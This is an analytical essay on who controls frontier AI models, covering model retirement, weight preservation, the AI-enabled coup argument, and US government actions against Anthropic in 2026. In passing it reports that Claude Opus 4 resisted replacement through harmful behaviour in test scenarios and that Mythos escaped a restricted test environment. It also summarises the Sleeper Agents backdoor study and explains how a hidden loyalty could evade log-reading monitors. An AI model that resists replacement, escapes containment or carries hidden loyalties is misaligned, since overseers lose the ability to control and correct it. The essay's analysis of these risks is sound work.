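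The company argues that Chinese law can force a parent company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its managers want. It also fears that such firms will build military applications or train rival models on Claude's answers. Ownership is easier to check than intentions, and a subsidiary can't credibly promise to defy its parent's government. But the rule applies equally to a Chinese-owned game studio in Berlin and an arms supplier, and a determined imitator can buy access through a reseller or under a false name. Honest subsidiaries probably bear most of the burden, and many of them can switch to a Chinese open-weight model.

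### The retirement of GPT-4o

A developer can also withdraw a model from everyone. GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for 451 days, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Protests spread under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT permanently on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now had the warmth people missed. That is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. If the figure also counts free users, who could not select GPT-4o, the share among users who could was higher.

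OpenAI had already made a less visible change to the service. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected a specific model such as GPT-4o (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

Two studies examined what the protesters said. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work. One user, who called the model a partner in a creative business, said losing it without notice was "a huge blow". Wu's collection covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack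 of an equivalent substitute.

These figures are shares of posts written by a small number of people. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to sort the posts into categories. The studies are good evidence of why people protested, but they can't show how most GPT-4o users felt.

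### Contract, reliance and attachment

A customer's contractual right to continued access depends on the terms of the contract. Someone who pays monthly for a chatbot generally buys a service whose models the provider may change, so they can cancel but can't insist on a particular model. A business with more bargaining power can ask for a named version and a minimum notice period.

OpenAI's practice reflects this difference. GPT-4o remained available to software developers through the programming interface after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI also offers larger customers older models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. But developers lost access to the version that matched ChatGPT's when OpenAI withdrew it on 17 February, and the newest version with a fixed date was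 from November 2024.

Even when a contract doesn't cover an issue, American courts sometimes enforce a promise if the person who made it should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking public promises about how long GPT-4o would last and of failing to give "plenty of notice". Promises this vague are a weak basis for a lawsuit, and a court would be more likely to award money than to order a company to keep a model running.

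The case for proper notice is much stronger. If a firm had 200 automated tasks built on a model, and each took half a day to test on a replacement, the testing would take 100 days of work. OpenAI's announcement left eleven working days, so the firm would have needed nine or ten people doing nothing else. Notice should depend on how long customers need to switch, which for a business is often months.

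The law gives little weight to users' attachment to a model, but a company that makes a chatbot warm and profits from the result has some responsibility for distress it could foresee. Users therefore have a fair claim to warning and to a copy of their conversations, but not to the model forever, partly because their attachment may itself be a reason to retire it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. If devoted users could keep a model like that in service, its developer would have less power to shut it down.

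### Keeping the weights of retired models

A petition called *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked OpenAI to publish the model and cited a promise by Anthropic as a precedent. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of future models in "significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences the model expresses, but does not promise to act on them.

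Anthropic's reasons include the loss to users and researchers and, more speculatively, the possibility that models have interests of their own. It is also concerned about safety because, in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and resorted to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other way to avoid replacement.

Storing a model's weights costs far less than keeping the model in service. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, which would cost about $31 a month to store at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Hyperstack's machines for running one copy cost about $46,000. Anthropic says it retires models because its costs rise roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

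The promise therefore preserves the option of bringing a model back, but gives nobody a right to use it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised it as a first step and named access to old models as the main thing still missing. Anthropic has since tried this with one model, Claude Opus 3, the subject of its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The model was the first to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026, and the company kept it available to paying subscribers afterwards. The promise also lapses if Anthropic fails, so it does not protect customers against that risk.

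### Who gives the orders inside a company

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave comparable decisions jointly to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", and had them inform the board.

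The people with this authority often can't carry out their own orders. Copying the weights requires permissions on the storage system, retraining requires access to the training machines, and stopping a service requires control of the software that runs it. A chief executive may have none of this access and have to ask engineers who do. Security teams commonly have standing permission to suspend an account or cut off a server, because an intruder could finish an attack before the board met.

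One employee can sometimes do more than the rules allow. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation, bypassing its review process. The change didn't require retraining the model or copying its weights. xAI responded by requiring review of every such change and setting up a 24-hour monitoring team.

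Staff can also overrule their superiors by acting together. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company could not run without its staff, and any leader who depends on hundreds of skilled people needs their cooperation in the same way.

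### The argument about AI-enabled coups

AI systems that can do the work of those people would weaken this restraint. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a few people could then seize control of a country. Their reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Seizing power illegally has always taken many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse or raise the alarm.
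2. AI systems may become able to do much of this work, including hacking, weapons design, planning and administration.
3. Whoever trains or commands these systems can make them loyal to a few people, either openly or through hidden training.
4. Those few may have exclusive access to the strongest systems, so that everyone who might resist them has only weaker ones.
5. A small group could therefore seize power with very little human help.

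A plot is much harder to keep secret when it has more helpers. If each helper independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, a plot with 100 helpers has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, and one with five has a 77% chance. The exact figures mean little because real conspirators influence and frighten each other, but cutting most of the people from a plot clearly removes most of the chances to stop it.

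It is less certain that AI can replace them. Mythos showed that a model can do expert work in hacking, but holding a country also means controlling streets, courts and barracks, and no company has machines for that. Davidson and his co-authors answer that armed forces are automating, and that someone might subvert the automated systems or already command them. A head of government has soldiers and legal authority and lacks only obedient AI systems, whereas a company chief has only the systems. The head of government is therefore the greater danger, though the danger is greatest if the two cooperate.

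There is some experimental evidence that models could have hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Responding to a simple trigger is much less complex than having a lasting loyalty that guides a model through unfamiliar situations. But a model that helps to train its successors could pass such a loyalty on without further action by the people who planted it.

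Glasswing is mixed evidence about exclusive access. OpenAI announced a restricted cybersecurity model soon after Mythos, and the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published findings with smaller public models, according to Schneier on Security. Anthropic expected many rivals to catch up within six to twelve months. Leads this short don't leave much time for a coup, but they could lengthen once AI does most AI research, because the leading developer would also have the best researchers. Outsiders may not know about a lead. The public first heard of Mythos through an accidental leak, as Scorah and Petras recount, and Glasswing partners had been using it for weeks before the announcement.

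An AI-enabled coup would require very capable AI, reliable control over it, a long lead over competitors and weak institutions all at once, so it is improbable in any given year, especially in a country with several competing developers and working courts. But the harm would be enormous and might be permanent, which is enough to justify modest precautions. Some of these would also help guard against AI systems seizing power for themselves. A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and could hardly use other people to keep it in check, which would make it easy for a misaligned system to take over.

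### What the remedies would cost

One remedy is to share access to the strongest systems, so that no group has them alone. Legislatures, courts, independent evaluators and rival companies could have models good enough to detect and resist a plot. This conflicts with the security advice to limit dangerous capabilities to a few users, since every additional user may misuse or lose them. Sharing with bodies that have reason to watch each other provides most of the protection without giving the public a model skilled at hacking.

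A cheaper safeguard is to record every use of a company's models by its staff, including the chief executive, and store the records where the people they describe can't delete them. Somebody still has to read the records. If another of the company's AI systems does this, whoever planted a hidden loyalty in the model being used could have planted it in the system reading the records too.

Requiring several approvers makes it harder for one person to retrain a model or use it without safeguards. Joint approval slows down routine research, so it makes sense to require it only for a short list of actions. It works badly if all the approvers report to the same chief executive. Including a board member or an outside body would help, though a board adds little if the chief executive can dismiss it.

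Outside auditors could check the logs and examine how the company trained its models. They would need deep access, which creates another route for theft, and with current methods they might miss a well-hidden loyalty. The government is the obvious auditor, but it too might attempt a coup. Audits would be safer if the auditors reported to a legislature or a court as well as to the executive.

Companies have published some of these controls. In its May 2025 report on its stronger security measures, Anthropic described a requirement that two people approve access to weights, though mainly as a defence against theft. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers important AI agents that the company uses only in-house, if they are a substantial advance in capability. Anthropic's promise to preserve models also covers in-house ones, but it does not limit who may use them.

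The published rules for customers are much more specific than those for staff. Anthropic limits an outside organisation in its top tier to 25 approved users, who need background checks and managed devices. The published staff policies at Anthropic and OpenAI include no comparable limit on how many employees may use a model without its safeguards. The public also relies largely on companies to report problems with their in-house models. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had broken out of a restricted test environment and emailed a researcher.

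## When a government withdraws or commands a company's model

In June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched them on Tuesday 9 June. Like the versions it sells now, they were one underlying model with different safeguards. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong filters, and a small number of Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic switched both off for every customer.

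### The order of 12 June

At 5:21pm Eastern time that day, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to apply for a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes him. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, and had no end date. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

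The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's letter cited legal authorities but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The administration said it feared hostile actors could get around the safeguards, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Politico, cited by Bove.

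Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. It said that no tester had found a general way past the safeguards, and that no developer could yet make a model that nobody could trick, so if every narrow bypass were grounds for a recall, developers could release almost nothing. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in a statute and based on technical facts.

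The government had a reasonable worry. Anthropic itself thought the model was too dangerous to release to the public without filters, so a reliable way past them would have given anyone with an account something close to Mythos 5. On the first day, officials could hardly have known whether a narrow bypass would lead to a wider one. That uncertainty is a good argument for a short pause while experts checked, but a weaker one for an open-ended order with no stated reasons. Anthropic's later tests support its account of the reported bypass, though it was testing its own product.

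Access came back in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

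The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several commitments. Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic then announced that it would give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quickly report serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but blocked more harmless programming requests. The commitments look more like promises than licence terms, but Anthropic knew by then that one letter could take its best product off the market.

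### Exports that never leave the country

Lutnick used export-control law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations. They cover more than shipments abroad:

| Term | What it means | Example with a controlled weights file |
|---|---|---|
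| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States | A developer in California sends the file to Toronto |
| Re-export | Sending a US item from one foreign country to another | The Toronto office sends it on to Paris |
| In-country transfer | Passing it to a new user or use within one foreign country | The Paris office gives it to another French firm |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The developer gives the file to an Indian engineer in San Francisco |

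The law treats a deemed export as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so an engineer with a green card isn't one.

Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for something that didn't need one before. It has regularly sent such "is informed" letters to American chip firms about specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took the same form but applied to every foreigner in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a specific leading AI model on national security grounds.

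The letter cited two legal authorities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second authority fits the order poorly, because the order also covered people with no obvious link to those services, such as a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person. Members of Congress asked about the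 order's basis and scope within a week, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both authorities concern exports, re-exports and transfers, so the order depended on treating the use of a hosted model as one of these. The published rules strongly suggest that it is not.

The regulations define a deemed export as a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends and receives text, but never receives the weights, the design or the code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also took the position that letting a foreigner use software over a network is not an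 export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS doesn't have the power yet. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, since legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

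The government's best reply is that access leaks some of the technology if a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers, a process called distillation. But the deemed-export rule already leaves out object code, the version of a program that machines run, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat distillation more strictly when it is a harder and less complete kind of reconstruction.

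The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, treating individual answers as controlled technology. This could work for an answer that explains how to build a controlled weapon, but it wouldn't justify an order covering whole models, because they also write things like recipes and cover letters.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* mentions that Anthropic could plausibly claim an exemption for widely disseminated software. But the company would have had difficulty arguing both that its users never receive the model and that it has disseminated the model widely. The order was also easier to defend for the few foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the file probably is a release.

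Under the published law, using a hosted model is not an export, but the government acted as if it were, and the company obeyed. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. Other developers now know that the government is willing to read the law this way, however a court might have ruled.

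### What became of the January 2025 rule

Lutnick didn't cite the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on closed weights, though it might seem a more natural basis for the order. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, but Mayer Brown wrote in June 2026 that the administration had a policy of not enforcing it. Both could be right if Commerce announced the repeal and stopped enforcing the rule but never formally removed it. The result is the same for a developer, except that the rule would be easier to revive if it was never formally removed.

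Even if fully enforced, the rule would not have covered what happened in June. It controlled a model's weights, so a developer would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, but not to let the model answer questions from abroad.

### Why a rule about nationality shut down two models

Lutnick's order did not prohibit Americans from using the models. Anthropic shut everyone out because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

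An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not her citizenship. A filter based on location would misclassify both a French citizen in Boston and an American in Paris. Many users, like the lawyer with the drafting tool, also reach Claude through another company's account, so Anthropic doesn't know who they are. Greenberg Traurig warns that the same problem arises with internal company tools and automated agents, where a foreign employee might use the model without realizing it.

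A quick check with a low error rate would still have let many people through. If Fable 5 had 50 million foreign users and the check wrongly admitted 1% of them, half a million people would have had access without a licence, and each could have counted as a violation. Anthropic could have built a better check in a few months, perhaps using passports, but it could not have built one on a Friday evening.

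Mythos 5 was an easier case because its users were a small number of organisations that Anthropic had already vetted, which may be why it came back first. Lutnick could attach a list of names to his letter, which was not possible for Fable 5. He avoided the nationality problem by exempting the foreign employees of every organisation on the list.

The shutdown also reached customers who had bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so using a second seller had not protected them. Anthropic had to restore access through those companies after the controls ended. Foreign customers had lost access because of a government they could not vote for, which set off a debate abroad about depending on American models.

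### The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses"

A few months earlier, another part of the same government had wanted more of Anthropic's technology, on terms the company refused. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

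In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

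President Trump responded the next day by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, though Anthropic would keep serving his own department for up to six months. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following day, Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei for the Pentagon, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

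### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two procurement laws that have to be challenged through different court procedures, so Anthropic sued twice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows the Washington case, which was still open in November 2026.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
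|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | Section 3252 of title 10, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's actions | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

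In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She ruled that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

She also found that once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. In a sworn statement on 17 March, Michael had said that Anthropic might well switch Claude off before or during a military operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update.

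The Washington court considered the 2018 law, whose definition is broader. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law also covers anything that might "manipulate" one. Anthropic argued that this wording still implied bad intent. The majority held instead that the test was what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable.

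Because the definitions differ, both courts could be right about the wording of their own law. They disagree more about how much to trust the government. Lin required officials to support their national security claims with evidence, and she found very little. The Washington majority said officials' national security assessments deserve more deference and found no breach of the Constitution.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. Morse (2026) thought in November that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

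### The case for each side

The Pentagon's case starts from the fact that soldiers' lives may depend on a tool. An army cannot plan operations that depend on a supplier that might object to a lawful mission, and voters cannot remove the head of a software company as they can a president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. It would be a poor arrangement in a war for officials to call Anthropic in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, as Michael says the company once proposed.

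Training can also build in limits that aren't in any contract. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the military has its own version. Still, a buyer can't tell what a model will refuse by inspecting its weights. Two of the three Washington judges raised this concern at the hearing in May, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

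Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon could have bought another model. Hegseth said that other suppliers had no such objections, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. Contractual limits also differ from sabotage because the buyer knows about them before signing. The government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. It threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, and negotiated with the company after designating it. In April, it began discussing how its agencies could use Mythos. In its petition to the full Washington court, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

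The Pentagon's argument is enough to justify choosing a different supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It gives much weaker support for banning dealings between Anthropic and a contractor whose use of Claude has nothing to do with the military. The black-box worry applies to every supplier of large models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect. The government's remaining reason was that officials did not trust Anthropic, which is a weak basis for trying to cut the company off from other customers.

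### Blocking, compelling and seizing

A government that wants control over a company's model can block others from using it, compel the company to supply or change it, or seize the weights and run the model itself. Refusing to buy the model doesn't count as control, since any customer can do that.

| Action | What the government needs | US record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A company that obeys orders | Done in June 2026 |
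| Compel | The company's cooperation, or a penalty severe enough to get it | Threatened in February 2026 |
| Seize | A copy of the weights, chips, engineers and legal authority | Not publicly tried |

Blocking is the easiest because the company does the work, and sometimes a request is enough. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI did this at the government's request and called it a short-term step. Just Security reports a suspicion that the government had singled Anthropic out because of the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI had no such dispute, but the government still asked it to limit its release, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

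Commanding a company's model is harder for a government than withdrawing it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a US president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. An order for more of what Anthropic already sells would be a fairly ordinary use of the Act. An order to supply Claude without limits on its use would go further, and under an order to retrain Claude to refuse less, Anthropic would have to make a product that doesn't exist yet. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court has had to decide what it allows in this dispute. The demand for six more months of service came closest to compulsion, but Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition.

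Compulsion also has a practical problem, because engineers forced to retrain a model can work slowly, do it badly or resign. Officials may not be able to tell whether poor results come from bad work or a hard problem. The government would then be relying on people it had coerced to retrain a system it wanted to trust in battle.

Seizing weights would differ from seizing a factory, because the government could take a copy and leave the company with the original. The Pentagon already had some of what a seizure would give it, since it or its contractors had a running copy of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off. Only a contract limited how they used it, and the Pentagon could probably have broken that contract without Anthropic noticing, because the company couldn't see the prompts. But the Pentagon would not have got the next version, and a model from early 2026 was well behind the best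 by the end of the year.

The main American precedent on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. President Truman had ordered his government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. A president who seized weights without a statute would face the same objection. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and Anthropic's weights would be extremely expensive. Lin cited *Youngstown* in August on a different question, whether Trump could tell agencies to stop using Claude. She rejected Anthropic's claim that he had clearly exceeded his powers.

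### Does the state already have the final say?

It is tempting to conclude from June that a state already controls every model made in its territory. The reasoning would be:

1. A developer's staff, offices and bank accounts are within reach of its government.
2. The government can therefore threaten the developer with ruin.
3. A developer that faces ruin will obey.
4. So the government has the final say over the developer's models.

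One letter was enough to stop a hosted model, and the letter's doubtful legal basis made little difference at the time. The controls lasted eighteen days, while Anthropic's San Francisco lawsuit took more than five months to reach its main ruling. A court can correct an unlawful shutdown, but perhaps only after the government has got what it wanted. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale.

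The third premise fails for the power to run a model. In February, the government threatened Anthropic with penalties that the company later estimated would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but Anthropic still refused the government's demand. The Pentagon then removed Claude from its systems, which left it with less access than before the demand. It could do without Claude because other companies would sell models to the Pentagon on its terms. If only one developer had a model that the military badly needed, the government would have more reason to compel the developer, and the developer would have more bargaining power.

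The conclusion also treats the government as a single actor. During 2026, the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Anthropic's models while other agencies were planning to use them, and a federal judge ruled against both the president's directive and Hegseth's boycott. If "the state" includes its courts, it may well have the final say over what an American developer must do, but that is very different from the president having the final say. The courts can protect a company only if it survives until they rule and officials obey the ruling.

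None of this applies to models whose weights have been published. Lutnick could cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide only because Anthropic had never released its weights.

The government may not always have trouble compelling use of a model. If AI systems come to replace skilled staff, which is a premise of the argument about coups, a government with a copy of the weights and enough chips could manage without the company's engineers, and a refusal like Anthropic's would be much less of an obstacle.

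## Depending on a model that another country can cut off

A country that relies on foreign models can lose access to them through a decision it has no part in. Around the time of the June 2026 order, news came out that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre had gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. B2B News' *The kill switch is real* objects that the country's main cyber defence agency now depends on access that Washington can withdraw. Mythos gives the agency stronger tools than it would otherwise have, but the risk from losing access grows if its staff become unable to do the work without it.

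### Stopping a service and reading its data

When the European Commission presented its technological sovereignty plans in June 2026, executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. She also named the US CLOUD Act as a reason American providers would struggle to meet the strictest new requirements. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, objects that she combined two different powers. The kill switch, in his sense, is a legal power to make a provider stop supplying a service. The "long arm" is a power to make a provider hand over data or help with surveillance while the service continues.

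The US government's power to cut off foreign users comes mainly from sanctions and export controls. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury can put a person or organisation on a sanctions list, and American firms must then stop doing business with them. The Commerce Department can forbid the supply of American technology by destination, use or type of user, as it did in June.

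Separate laws govern the disclosure of data. The CLOUD Act covers ordinary legal demands for data that a provider controls abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel a provider to secretly help monitor foreigners outside the United States. Congress let that section lapse in June 2026, but collection under existing approvals continues into 2027. Under an executive order, intelligence agencies can also tap foreign networks without a provider's help.

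The laws on surveillance and on cutting off services are separate, so limiting one power doesn't limit the other. Under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, for example, the United States has accepted limits on its surveillance of Europeans and a court to review complaints, but these would not stop it from cutting off a European ministry's chatbot.

If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the only key, a provider ordered to disclose them can hand over only scrambled data. Encryption offers less protection when the customer uses a language model, because the model has to work on the readable text of a request. Confidential computing can hide that text from the host while the model runs, though Chavez considers it an incomplete answer so far. Encryption also generally leaves metadata exposed, such as who sent a request and when.

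Encryption does not protect against a cut-off, because the provider can comply with the order by stopping service, without reading any data. A ministry that holds its own encryption keys would still be unable to reach the machines that store its files.

People affected by a cut-off will notice it, but customers may never learn that a provider has disclosed their data. Microsoft did say in its report for the second half of 2025 that it had given the US government a European business customer's content. However, US law lets companies publish the number of national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay.

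### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague used email hosted by Microsoft. In early 2025, the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost access to his email account.

Accounts differ on who disconnected Khan. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court made the decision. Chavez recounts that, according to later reporting, Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely, and that the company then corrected its testimony as inaccurate. If that reporting is right, the warning was enough to get Khan disconnected, and Microsoft didn't need to switch anything off itself.

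The dispute matters for judging Microsoft's conduct, but on either account, a sanction against one man put the whole court's email at risk because the provider was American.

The court could have protected itself fairly cheaply by moving its email to a European host, since many companies offer similar services, but Fable 5 users had no equivalent to move to. The sanction also had a named target, so other Microsoft customers had little reason to fear for their own accounts, whereas the June order applied to every foreigner. The June order is therefore the harder test for any remedy, which would have had to keep the service running despite the order.

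### The EU's four levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal published nine days before the June order, is the largest attempt at a remedy. Its explanatory memorandum says three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. It warns of foreign access to data and of "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" that could disrupt services.

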